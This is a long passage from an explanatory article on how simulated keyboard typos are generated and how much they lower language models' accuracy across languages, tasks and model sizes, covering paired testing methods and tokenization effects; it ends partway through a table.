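*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) tests how well question-answering systems cope with errors introduced by keyboards, speech recognition and machine translation. Its simple typo generator gives each word a 25% chance of an error, which it makes by replacing one random letter with a neighbour from the same keyboard row. For example, "What has a Lama determined to do?" becomes "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?"

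Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, generated typos from the positions of the keys instead of a list of neighbours. They were designing a system for people with severe motor impairments who type with their eyes, so they simulated a gaze that lands beside the intended key. Their keyboard has three unstaggered rows of ten square keys. For each keypress, the program draws a point from a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in both directions) centred on the intended key, and enters the character of whichever key the point falls on.

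The only setting is the spread σ, the standard deviation of the bell curve measured in key widths. The point stays within the right column if it lands less than half a key width to either side, and the same holds for the row. The probability of hitting the intended key is therefore

(2Φ(1/(2σ)) − 1)²

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For σ = 0.3 the expression in brackets is 0.904 and its square is 0.818, so 18% of presses miss. For σ = 0.5 the figure is 53%. These numbers apply to a key with other keys on all sides. Cai and colleagues report error rates of 13% and 44% of characters for the whole keyboard. The rates are probably lower because 17 of the 26 letters are in the top or bottom row, where a point that strays off the keyboard has no wrong key to land on.

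The Gaussian model makes distant keys less likely without excluding them. The table shows what replaces a mistyped S under each rule.

| Rule | Replacement for S |
|---|---|
| Same-row neighbours | A or D, 50% each |
| All touching keys, equal chances | A, D, W, E, Z or X, 17% each |
| Gaussian on a square grid, σ = 0.3 | A, D, W or X, 24% each; Q, E, Z or C, 1% each |
| Gaussian on a square grid, σ = 0.5 | A, D, W or X, 20% each; Q, E, Z or C, 5% each; keys further away, 1% in total |

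The Gaussian model makes diagonal slips rare, as they are in real typing, so it improves on giving every neighbouring key an equal chance. But its spread is the same in every direction, which makes a slip to the key above as likely as a slip to the key beside it. In the data that Grudin reanalysed, same-row errors were almost three times as common as same-column errors. Making the spread wider horizontally than vertically would match real typing better, and so would staggering the rows.

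The rates Cai and colleagues chose are also far too high for ordinary typing. If 13% of characters are wrong, half of five-letter words contain an error, and at 44% about 94% do. Their users enter only the first letter of each word, so "Would you like to sit down" takes six keypresses. A typo can turn the resulting "wyltsd" into "wy!tsd" because their grid has an exclamation mark next to L.

| | NoiseQA | Gaussian model | MulTypo |
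|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Same row | Any key, less likely with distance | Same row |
| Choice of word | Equal chances | None, each keypress can miss | Square root of length |
| Choice of letter | Equal chances | None, each keypress can miss | Never the first, later ones favoured |
| Kinds of error | Replacement | Replacement | All four |
| Amount | 25% of words | 13% or 44% of characters | Set by the tester, as a share of words |

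How often a misspelling appears depends on the generator's design, and some designs can't produce it at all. When the NoiseQA program damages "noise", it produces "noide" 10% of the time. It has a one in five chance of picking the S and a one in two chance of replacing it with D. MulTypo produces "noide" about 4% of the time, because most of its errors are of other kinds. Neither can produce "noize", since Z is in a different row from S.

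### Do the errors look real?

In the human test by Zhao and colleagues, English readers judged an average of 10.0 of 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of 15 from the program that didn't use the keyboard layout. MulTypo also did significantly better in ten of the eleven other languages tested. The exception was Arabic, where readers judged 6.0 MulTypo sentences natural and 6.6 of the others, a difference that could be chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their algorithm may not account for some properties of particular languages.

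The result shows that readers can tell keyboard errors from arbitrary ones, at least in most languages. It's weaker evidence that MulTypo reproduces the typos people make. Two thirds of the sentences had typos in 40% or 70% of their words, more than almost anyone would send, and readers found the text less natural as the rate rose. In Armenian, Bengali and Georgian, more than half of the participants had only a basic command of the language. A reader can also recognise a neighbouring-key error as plausible without knowing how often such errors occur.

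Ravichander and colleagues made a more direct comparison by collecting real errors in the same questions. Three people retyped 1,190 questions. They could see the original, so they didn't have to know how to spell a name, but they couldn't see what they were typing and so couldn't correct their mistakes.

| | Program | People retyping |
|---|---|---|
| Characters wrong | 4.11% | 1.78% |
| Words wrong | 23.93% | 7.42% |

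The program damaged more than three times as many words as the people who retyped the questions. BERT, a language model from 2018, was scored from 0 to 100 on how many words its answers shared with the correct ones. Its score fell by 11.0 points on the program's questions and by 2.8 on the retyped ones. The loss per damaged word was fairly similar, which suggests that the program's main fault was damaging too many words. Testers can fix this by lowering the program's error rate to match the people's.

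The kinds of error also differed. One person typed "WHat has a Lama determied to do?", holding the shift key too long and leaving out a letter. An adjacency map produces neither mistake. Ravichander and colleagues also tried a list of 1,742 keyboard errors from Wikipedia's common misspellings. People made these errors in real writing, but the list covers only 1,489 words, so it leaves all other words unchanged.

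### Phones, autocorrect and proofreading

An adjacency map describes a finger landing on the wrong key, but the text can still change before the message arrives. On a touchscreen, software that infers the intended letters from the taps may correct the slip, so someone who hits D instead of S while typing "noise" can still see "noise" on the screen. If the software guesses wrong, it is more likely to produce another word than a string like "noide".

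Touchscreens also produce errors that have nothing to do with neighbouring keys. *KeySense* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people rest all ten fingers on a tablet, where an ordinary touchscreen would treat every contact as a keypress. The system filtered out most of the resting fingers but still had to work out words from noisy strings of letters. On artificial test data, its first guess was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 75.7% and 79.3% for two statistical methods. A generator for phone or tablet text would need to imitate both the taps and the software that interprets them.

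Writers correct many of their own typos, and they catch some kinds more often than others. Most programs underline "noide" in red but not "noose", so a writer who glances at the screen will probably fix the first and may miss the second. The typos that remain should therefore include a larger share of real words than a generator produces. A tester could imitate this by discarding most of the generated typos that aren't in a dictionary. Even the retyped questions in *NoiseQA* probably contain more errors than ordinary writing, because the people who typed them couldn't see their mistakes.

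### Korean letter blocks

Korean letters, called jamo, are grouped into syllable blocks. The block 감 (gam) consists of three letters, ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ, and takes three keypresses. If the typist hits ㅓ instead of the neighbouring ㅏ, the result is 검 (geom), a different but valid block. Leaving out the last letter gives 가 (ga), which is also valid. A generator that treats each block as one character can't make these errors, because no key produces a whole block.

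Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, built a generator that splits Korean syllable blocks into letters, changes a letter and reassembles the blocks. It picks replacements from at most the two nearest neighbours of each key on the standard Korean keyboard. They applied five kinds of error to 35,030 exam questions, at rates from 5% to 25% of the syllables (or of the spaces, for missing spaces), and left the answer options free of typos. They then tested four models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters.

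Lee and Lee checked that the errors were realistic by comparing their categories with 729,755 errors from a public collection of Korean keyboard and voice input. The categories covered 96.2% of those errors. The table shows how common each type was among the keyboard errors, along with the accuracy of one of the models, EXAONE 7.8B, averaged over the five rates. The model's accuracy on clean questions was 47.2%.

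| Error | Share of real keyboard errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Letter replaced | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| Last letter of a block missing | 19.6% | 43.3% |
| Letter repeated | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| Space missing | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Letters swapped within a block | 3.9% | 41.4% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several categories. The most common error, a missing space, did almost no harm, while the rarest did the most. At the highest error rate, accuracy fell by up to 10 points. To estimate the loss an average Korean user would see, a test would have to weight each result by how often the error occurs, rather than weighting all five types equally.

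The figures for swapped and repeated letters may also overstate the harm these typos do. When the generator swaps letters, it leaves them loose, as in ㄱㅁㅏ. A real Korean keyboard would join the last two into the block 마, so the text would be less broken. The generator also leaves a repeated letter loose after its block, as in 나ㄴ, where a real keyboard would often join it to the block and give 난. Random variation is a smaller concern, because when Lee and Lee regenerated the whole test with different random choices, each model's average accuracy moved by at most 0.07 points.

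### Japanese input conversion

Japanese typists usually enter the sound of a word in Latin letters, and a program called an input method editor converts it into Japanese characters. One wrong key can therefore change several characters. A typist who hits T instead of R in "noseru" ("to place on") types "nosetu", which the program may convert into の節 (roughly "the phrase of").

The generator in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* also converts Japanese text into Latin letters, introduces an error, and converts the result back. Eleven models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters then answered 384 multiple-choice questions that had errors in about 10% of the eligible characters or words.

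| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean | 60.9% |
| Two Latin letters swapped | 56.2% |
| One Latin letter replaced | 54.2% |
| Wrong word with the same sound | 60.5% |
| English word typed in Japanese mode | 60.9% |
| Full-width letters and digits | 61.0% |

Replacements did the most harm, but they weren't limited to neighbouring keys. The program replaces a vowel with any other vowel and a consonant with any other consonant, so "tango" (word) can become "hango" even though T and H don't touch. Restricting replacements to neighbouring keys would be a small change to the program, and would show whether slips that Japanese typists are likely to make cause the same loss.

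Choosing a wrong word with the same sound can change a question's meaning, for example by replacing "currently" with "original sin". Models could often work out the answer from the rest of the question. But the program makes this error only with words from a fixed list, so some questions may have contained nothing to change. The difference of 0.4 points is also fewer than two questions per model, which is too few to support a conclusion.

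### Software defaults

Many testers use an existing library instead of writing a generator, so the library's default settings determine most of the choices described above. By default, nlpaug's keyboard function alters 30% of the words and 30% of the letters in each altered word. An altered ten-letter word therefore has three errors, far more than most people make in a single word. The defaults also allow digits and special characters, so "noise" can become "n9ise".

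By default, nlpaug damages at most ten words per text. It damages nine words in a 30-word message, or 30%, but only ten in a 200-word passage, or 5%. Someone who compares short and long texts with these settings may conclude that models handle typos better in long texts, when a smaller share of the words in those texts was damaged.

LangCheck, a toolkit for testing applications built on language models, uses nlpaug's keyboard function but changes several defaults. It alters 10% of the letters in each chosen word, removes the ten-word limit, and leaves out digits and special characters. A ten-letter word therefore gets one error instead of the three it would get with nlpaug's defaults.

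TextFlint, a toolkit for robustness tests, changes 20% of the letters in a word and skips words with fewer than four letters. In "The noise from the street kept her awake", it skips three of the eight words. It also never changes "not" or "no". This avoids accidentally reversing the meaning of a question, but it leaves out a mistake that real users make, since hitting one neighboring key turns "not" into "nor" or "hot".

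In TextAttack, a toolkit for finding inputs that make models fail, the keyboard function is called a "swap", but it replaces letters rather than transposing them. By default, it returns one random replacement and may change the first or last letter of a word. Another setting returns every possible replacement, which is useful when searching for the typo that worsens the model's performance the most.

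To test whether the keyboard layout matters, testers can compare adjacent-key errors with arbitrary ones. nlpaug has a second function that introduces arbitrary wrong letters, also damaging 30% of words and 30% of their letters. It skips words with fewer than four letters by default, so the tester should set the same minimum length in both functions. Otherwise, the functions may damage different words, which could cause a difference in accuracy unrelated to the layout.

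## Measuring how much accuracy typos cost

Most published accuracy losses at ordinary typo rates are only a few points, and a model's score can change that much for reasons unrelated to typos. A small loss can be attributed to typos only if the test rules those reasons out.

### A paired test

A sound test uses the same questions clean and mistyped, since a second set might simply be easier. For each question i, let c_i be 1 if the model answers the clean version correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let m_i be the same for the mistyped version. Hu and colleagues define the change in accuracy over N questions as

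(1/N) × Σ (m_i − c_i)

Typos change a model's measured accuracy only through the questions they "break" (right when clean, wrong when mistyped) or "fix" (wrong when clean, right when mistyped).

Suppose that on a 200-question test, typos make a model miss 10 questions it had answered correctly and correctly answer 4 it had missed. Accuracy falls by 3 points. But if typos made no difference, each of the 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur 18% of the time. With ten times as many questions and a split of 100 to 40, chance would produce a result at least that uneven less than once in a million tests. This calculation is McNemar's test, and Hu and colleagues use a version of it.

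A typo can turn a model's wrong answer into a right one, partly because the model's answer can change even when the question doesn't. Hu and colleagues ran the same clean questions twice and found that 7.5% of the results flipped, even though they had set the models to pick the most probable token at every step. They attribute this to the way the software processes questions in batches and to the varying order in which the hardware adds numbers. Adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding, which can change the token the model picks when two are almost equally probable. The rest of the answer then follows from that token.

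In a test of 200 questions, 7.5% is 15 flipped results. If each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, the score will typically move by about four questions (the square root of 15), or two points, even without typos. So a tester who sees a two-point drop in a single run can't yet attribute it to typos.

More questions and repeated runs reduce this problem. Testers usually repeat a run with several seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices) so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. The draw hardly matters in a large enough test. In Lee and Lee's Korean test, the draw changed the score by at most 0.57 points for any combination of model, error type and typo rate.

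Testers also have to guard against typos that change a question's meaning. Hu and colleagues did not alter numbers, and their specification describes the mistyped words as non-words, so their program appears to exclude slips like "pill" to "pull". They also had a language model judge whether each altered question still meant the same as the original. Adjacent-key typos lowered accuracy by 5.0% in relative terms on all questions and by 4.6% on those that passed this check, so changes in meaning explain little of the loss. The judge, Qwen2.5 7B, was also one of the models tested, and it may have rejected some questions only because it couldn't read them.

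Errors in automatic grading can also distort the results. *Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. As the typo rate rose to 16%, accuracy fell by 9% for Claude Opus, a large model from Anthropic, and rose by 22% for the smaller Claude Haiku. The grading program checked only the last block of code in each answer. Haiku often wrote several blocks, but with heavy typos it switched to a single block about 20% of the time, so the program checked all of its code. When the researchers graded every block, the improvement disappeared. That grading change alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a much larger difference than typos usually make.

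Limits on answer length carry a similar risk. Zhao and colleagues stopped mathematics answers after 200 tokens. If typos in a problem lead a model to write a longer solution, the limit may cut it off before the final answer, and the model will appear to have misunderstood the question.

### Results for five open models

Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4. Three of their six test sets contain school mathematics problems (GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and GSM1k). HumanEval contains short Python programming tasks, MMLU-Pro has science questions with ten answer options, and TruthfulQA has multiple-choice questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Every model answered 200 questions from each set, or all 164 from HumanEval, at each of five seeds. The typos were only in the wording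 of the questions, not in the answer formats or in the code and worked examples in the programming tasks.

The table gives average accuracy on clean questions and the change in points for four kinds of error.

| Test set | Clean accuracy | Adjacent key | Arbitrary letter | Two letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.8% | −4.2 | −5.1 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 67.9% | −4.1 | −5.0 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
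| GSM1k | 65.1% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −1.1 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.6% | −1.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 58.6% | −4.1 | −4.8 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 |

The average losses across all six sets, 3.07 points for adjacent keys and 3.61 for arbitrary letters, are fairly reliable because each comes from about 29,000 pairs of answers. If the flips that occur without typos were independent, they would change an average over that many pairs by less than 0.2 points. Single runs varied much more. On GSM8K, the loss from adjacent-key typos had a standard deviation of 3.3 points around its average of 4.2, so a tester with one model and one seed could easily have reported a loss of 1 point or 7.

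The half-point advantage of adjacent-key errors over arbitrary ones is less certain. Hu and colleagues report it as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but they count 25 combinations of model and seed as separate evidence when those come from only five models. On GSM1k, adjacent-key errors did slightly more harm than arbitrary ones. To explain the overall advantage, Hu and colleagues conjecture that QWERTY separates letters that often occur together, so hitting a neighbouring key is less likely to produce a plausible fragment of another word.

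Accuracy fell about as much on TruthfulQA as on GSM8K, so mathematics isn't clearly more fragile than multiple choice in these results. Accuracy fell little on MMLU-Pro, but the models got only a third of its questions right without typos, which left fewer correct answers to lose. The small drop on HumanEval may be due to its worked examples, which show what the program should do even if the description has errors.

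The models may have seen GSM8K in training, so typos could lower accuracy by making familiar problems harder to recognise. This may explain part of the loss from adjacent-key errors, which was smaller on GSM1k, a set of newly written problems. But more than half of the loss remained on GSM1k. The loss on GSM-Symbolic, which uses GSM8K problems with new names and numbers, was almost the same as on GSM8K.

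Hu and colleagues also had the models answer questions phrased the way people speak. These spoken versions lowered accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms, compared with an average of 3.0% across six kinds of typing error. However, an arbitrary wrong letter lowered accuracy more than the mildest spoken version did.

### How many typos a model can absorb

The losses in the table all come from one fixed amount of noise. In another experiment on two models and three test sets, Hu and colleagues varied the share of words with an error from 6% to 100%, with one to three errors in each affected word. Accuracy held until about 12% of words had an error, then fell steeply. They report losses of 30.5 and 39.7 points on GSM8K when every word had an error.

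If each mistyped word had a fixed chance of spoiling the answer, this curve would fall fastest over the first few typos, because later ones would often hit questions the model was already getting wrong. A flat start followed by a steep fall suggests that each typo does more harm when there are others. A model can probably work out "noide" from the words around it, but only while most of those words are intact.

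The flat range could include a loss of a point or two, which would be hard to see in an average over six combinations of model and test set. The 12% mark is still useful for comparison with real typing. The people who retyped questions for *NoiseQA* without seeing their text made errors in 7.4% of words, which is inside the flat range.

Several errors in one word do more harm than the same number spread across several words. Three errors per word in 20% of words did about twice as much damage as one error per word in 50% of words, although the totals were similar (60 and 50 errors per hundred words). One error can turn "noise" into "noide", but three can turn it into "bpide", which few people could read even in a sentence. nlpaug's default setting, which changes 30% of the letters in each chosen word, is therefore a severe test.

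Reporting the share of characters changed, rather than words, doesn't make different kinds of errors comparable either. When 15.7% of characters had changed, replacing letters lowered accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Hu and colleagues link this difference to how many of the question's original tokens remain.

### Eighteen models in twelve languages

Zhao and colleagues used MulTypo, their keyboard-based typo generator, to test 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. They took three sizes each from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. At each size, they tested a base model, trained only to continue text, and an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests. They introduced typos into 10%, 40% or 70% of words.

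The tests cover five kinds of task. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Belebele tests reading comprehension, MMMLU uses exam questions, MGSM uses school mathematics problems, and Flores200 tests translation. Each prompt normally began with three worked examples, which also contained typos but kept their correct answers.

Scores fell as the typo rate rose in every model family and task, but by very different amounts. At a typo rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned Qwen models scored almost the same on XNLI as on clean text, but dropped from just over 50 to about 45 on Belebele. Their mathematics score fell from about 40 on clean text to about 27 at a typo rate of 70%. Even at that rate, the OLMo models lost less than 10 points on XNLI, although their training data is mostly English and the test covers seven languages.

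Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt multi-step reasoning more than simple classification. This is plausible, since one misread word early in a calculation can spoil every later step. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. Guessing gets a third of XNLI answers right but almost no mathematics problems, so mathematics scores can drop much further.

They also tested the Qwen models on 60 harder problems per language from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy again fell as typos increased for nearly every combination of model and language. With only 60 problems, each one changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, so the test is better evidence that typos reduce accuracy than of how much they reduce it.

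Adding three worked examples to a prompt that had none raised the scores of the Gemma and Qwen models, but the gap between their scores on clean and mistyped questions stayed almost the same.

Results also varied by language. The table shows how much the score for each language changed at a typo rate of 10%, relative to the score on clean text and averaged over all tasks available in that language.

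| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.0% | −5.6% | −3.0% |
| French | −2.8% | −3.3% | −6.3% |
| German | −1.5% | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| Greek | +0.2% | −6.5% | −5.1% |
| Russian | −11.9% | −4.7% | −15.8% |
| Arabic | −9.7% | −5.5% | −6.9% |
| Hindi | −9.4% | −10.0% | −8.6% |
| Bengali | −10.6% | −17.5% | −5.9% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are most robust in languages that have plenty of training data and use the Latin alphabet. The Gemma results fit this fairly well, apart from Greek. They also write that the drop for English is among the lowest in all three model families, but the Qwen models lost less accuracy in French, German, Russian and Arabic than in English.

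OLMo's small loss in Bengali doesn't indicate robustness, because it scored only 20.3 on clean Bengali text and had little accuracy to lose. The tasks also differ between languages, which may explain part of the difference in results. Typos are unlikely to have made Gemma better at English. Zhao and colleagues generated answers with default sampling settings, which can give different answers to the same prompt, and they don't report rerunning the clean questions to see how much scores vary without typos.

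Typos in the source text generally did less harm when models translated from English than when they translated into it. The difference was clearest for languages with little training data and their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. This supports the idea that models are better at correcting for typos in languages that were common in their training data.

### Model size and instruction tuning

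Whether larger models handle typos better depends on how you measure the accuracy loss. Zhao and colleagues report it as a share of the score on text without typos. The table also gives it in points, calculated from their figures for instruction-tuned models at a typo rate of 10%.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% (2.4 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) | 3.7% (2.3 points) |
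| OLMo | 9.5% (1.7 points) | 7.9% (2.5 points) | 4.3% (1.7 points) |
| Qwen | 5.7% (1.7 points) | 8.2% (4.0 points) | 5.7% (2.9 points) |

In the Gemma and OLMo families, larger models lose a smaller percentage of their clean score to typos, but the number of points lost hardly changes with size. The large Gemma model scores far higher than the small one on clean text and loses about the same number of points, so its percentage loss is smaller. The point loss measures how many more wrong answers typos cause, and by that measure a larger model offers little protection. It still answers many more mistyped questions correctly because it is more accurate overall.

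*LANTERN* (2026), a study of how noise affects models on harder question sets, also found no clear relationship between model size and robustness to typos. Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, had the largest drop in accuracy on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored slightly higher with typos than without them on MMLU-Pro. *LANTERN* concludes that robustness depends on the model and the test, and that training data quality probably matters.

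The five models that Hu and colleagues tested are too close in size to settle the question. They also ran Qwen3 32B but left it out of their results because they had to compress its weights to fit it on their hardware. Compression could change how a model handles typos, so a comparison with the smaller models would have been misleading.

Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text without making models more robust. On mathematics, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to about 33 when 40% of words had typos. Zhao and colleagues note that such losses were often at least as large as the base models' losses. Here too, a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose, so the result doesn't show that tuning made the models worse at reading typos.

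### Does the keyboard layout matter?

Hu and colleagues found only a half-point difference between typos that used adjacent letters and typos that used arbitrary ones. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger gap between MulTypo and the cruder program that ignores the keyboard. The table shows Gemma 3 4B's mathematics scores with typos from each program and with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history.

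| Words with typos | Layout-free program | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

The layout-free typos did far more damage at every rate, but the layout may not be the only difference between the two programs. MulTypo also protects digits and number words, spares the first letter of each word, and favours long words. Zhao and colleagues describe the cruder program only as applying the same four kinds of error without regard to the layout. They don't say whether it follows these other rules.

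If the program doesn't protect numbers from typos, that could easily produce a gap of this size. If a problem contains four numbers and each word has a 10% chance of an error, at least one number will be wrong in 34% of problems. That share rises to 87% at a 40% error rate and 99% at 70%. The model still scored 12.0 at 70%, so some of the numbers probably remained readable. The program may have protected them or rarely picked short words, or a model may still be able to read "10p00" as 1,000.

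The other tasks don't settle the matter. In a separate comparison using Qwen3 4B, Zhao and colleagues found significant differences between the programs at every typo rate for mathematics and reading comprehension, but at none for XNLI or the exam questions. Unprotected numbers would cause a large gap in mathematics. The gap in reading comprehension suggests that something else contributes, which could be either damage to first letters or the choice of wrong letter.

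The experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence on the effect of keyboard layout because it varies only the replacement letter. It keeps the type and number of errors the same and leaves numbers in the text unchanged in both conditions. The gap on GSM8K was 0.9 points. The 16.7-point gap in the MulTypo comparison at the 40% rate shouldn't be attributed to key adjacency until someone repeats that comparison with equally strict controls.

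The published software makes such a test fairly easy. cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, available on GitHub, lets users turn number protection on or off and define their own keyboards. A tester could define a keyboard with the letters in random order, so that "neighbouring" keys are arbitrary letters while every other rule stays the same. Unlike the version in the paper, the package counts keys in the rows above and below as neighbours, so its typos won't exactly match those behind the published scores.

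In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the Wikipedia errors usually did more harm than MulTypo's typos, and not only in mathematics, though some of the Wikipedia errors also change a word's meaning. Across five tasks and three typo rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo's typos in 12 of the 15 comparisons. MulTypo's harm fell between that of the cruder program and that of the Wikipedia errors in only two, although Zhao and colleagues write that it generally does.

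### Ordinary typo rates

The two studies' findings on light noise are much closer when the comparison covers only English, the one language that Hu and colleagues tested. They found that accuracy held until about 12% of words had an error. Zhao and colleagues write that even minor noise largely impairs performance, but the larger losses in their study came mostly from other languages. In English, at a typo rate of 10%, the OLMo models lost 1.7 points and the Qwen models lost 3.5, while the Gemma models gained 1.1, for an average loss of about 1.4 points.

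The prompts also differ. Zhao and colleagues put typos into all the text from the test set, including reading passages, answer options and worked examples, while Hu and colleagues put them only in the question. At the same typo rate, a model in the MulTypo tests therefore faced more errors in total and had fewer clean words to help it.

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up* estimates the human typo rate at about 3% and reports that the Claude models were mostly robust at that level. In its sample text, the 16% setting damages half of the words, so the rate must refer to characters. If 3% of characters are wrong, 14% of five-letter words contain an error, which is close to the level at which Hu and colleagues saw accuracy begin to fall. It is encouraging that such different tests agree, though neither used typos made by people.

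A loss of one or two points can still matter if a system relies on the model's confidence. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tested models that choose from a fixed set of decisions, with confidence thresholds set so that 95% of the decisions the system accepts should be right. Typos, alone or combined with other noise such as missing accents, lowered the accuracy of the model Jev by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. The thresholds had been set on clean text, and some of the added errors were in decisions the system accepted, which was enough to push the accuracy of those decisions below the 95% target.

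### Frontier models

Nearly all of these results come from small open models. Tests of stronger models exist but are few and limited.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. On clean questions, its standard mode had the highest accuracy of any model in the study, at 90.8%. Its thinking mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering, was almost as accurate. But with keyboard noise at a rate of 0.1, the thinking mode's accuracy fell by an average of 14.7 points, more than that of any other frontier configuration in the study. The drop was largest on school mathematics and smallest on yes-or-no reading questions.

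This is a surprisingly large loss for such a capable model, and it conflicts with a trial by Hu and colleagues in which thinking greatly reduced the harm from typos. The samples were small, at 100 questions. If typos turned 17 right answers wrong and 2 wrong answers right, the loss would be 15 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The result justifies testing thinking modes properly, but it doesn't establish that they increase the harm from typos.

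*Brittlebench* (2026) measured how two commercial models from 2025 respond to prompt changes, including typos and altered spacing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much accuracy from changes to individual words as open models did. GPT-5, set to minimal thinking, had the largest drops in points despite its high accuracy on clean text. Those drops combine several kinds of change, so they don't measure the effect of typos alone.

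Lee and Lee repeated part of their Korean test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and on Qwen3 235B, which is about thirty times the size of the largest model in their main experiment. Errors within syllable blocks again lowered both models' accuracy more than missing spaces did, so the weakness isn't confined to small models. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, so GPT-5.4 is the only flagship model from 2026 in any of these studies. There appears to be no published typo test of the stronger models released since.

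## What one wrong letter does to the tokens and to the reading of the word

A wrong letter often replaces one familiar token with several fragments, but the model can still answer correctly if it recovers the intended word from those fragments and the rest of the sentence. The accuracy lost to typos therefore depends on how much they change the tokens and how well the model recovers the intended words.

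### How a tokenizer splits a mistyped word

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to divide text into tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes it as keeping frequent words whole and splitting rare ones into pieces. Before training a model, its developers run a program that splits every word in a large collection of text into single characters. The program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times to produce an ordered list of merges. The tokenizer then splits new text into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

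Suppose a very small tokenizer has learned only four merges:

1. n + o → no
2. i + s → is
3. is + e → ise
4. no + ise → noise

The word "noise" starts as `n o i s e`. Four merges turn it into `no i s e`, then `no is e`, then `no ise`, and finally the single token `noise`. The typo "noide" starts as `n o i d e`. The first merge gives `no i d e`, but the other three need an `s`, so the word stays in four tokens.

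The number of fragments depends on which letter is wrong.

| Wrong letter | Typo | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| N | boise | b, o, ise |
| O | npise | n, p, ise |
| I | nouse | no, u, s, e |
| S | noide | no, i, d, e |
| E | noisr | no, is, r |

An error in the I or the S blocks three of the four merges, while an error in any other letter blocks two.

Real tokenizers have far more merges, so their fragments are longer and are sometimes words themselves. Kaplan and colleagues give three misspellings of "development", which is normally a single token.

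| Error | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | develpoment | de, vel, p, oment |
| One letter missing | develoment | de, vel, oment |
| One letter added | develfopment | dev, elf, op, ment |

A replaced letter breaks up a word in the same way as these misspellings, though none of them is an adjacent-key typo. The second misspelling has ten of the eleven letters in the right order but shares no token with the correct word. The third contains the token "elf", which the model learned to use from texts about elves, and that doesn't help it read about development.

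### When the typo is another word

In "Take one pull after meals", where "pull" should be "pill", the model receives no odd fragments to suggest an error. The only clue is that "pull" doesn't fit the context, and some sentences lack that clue too. "She forgot about the pill" can become "She forgot about the poll", which makes sense but means something else.

A typo is more likely to turn a short word into another everyday word. Two of the twelve adjacent-key misspellings of "pill" are everyday words ("pull" and "poll"), compared with one of the 22 for "noise".

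Real-word typos have received little separate attention. In the closest test, Hu and colleagues replaced words in mathematics problems with others that sound the same, such as "weak" for "week". Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.33 points, but 99.0% of the original tokens were unchanged. The questions averaged 41 words, so the program changed less than one token per question on average, and many questions probably contained no swap. "Weak" also sounds like the intended word, and common misspellings of this type appear in ordinary text. A typo such as "pull" for "pill" keeps neither the sound nor the meaning of the intended word, so the small loss is limited evidence of how models handle real-word typos.

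### How much of the original question remains

Hu and colleagues measured the damage to tokens in two ways. The first, token survival, is the share of the clean question's tokens that remain after the change. The second is the share of the altered question's tokens that are new.

Suppose each word in "The noise from the street kept her awake" is one token, and the toy tokenizer splits the typo "noide" into four. Seven of the eight original tokens remain, so token survival is 87.5%. Four of the altered sentence's eleven tokens (36%) are new. If the typo is instead "noose", and "noose" is a single token, survival is still 87.5% but only one token in eight is new. Token survival therefore gives the same score to an obvious non-word and to a real word that changes the sentence's meaning.

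Across 18 ways of altering the questions, token survival had a correlation of +0.79 with the change in accuracy. A correlation of +1 would mean that accuracy rose in a perfectly straight line as more tokens survived, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The share of new tokens had a correlation of only −0.28 with the change in accuracy. Hu and colleagues conclude that destroying tokens lowers accuracy and that adding new ones does little harm.

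The table shows the survival rates they give for five of these changes.

| Change to the question | Original tokens remaining | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken version compressed into textbook style | 52.1% | −15.3 points |
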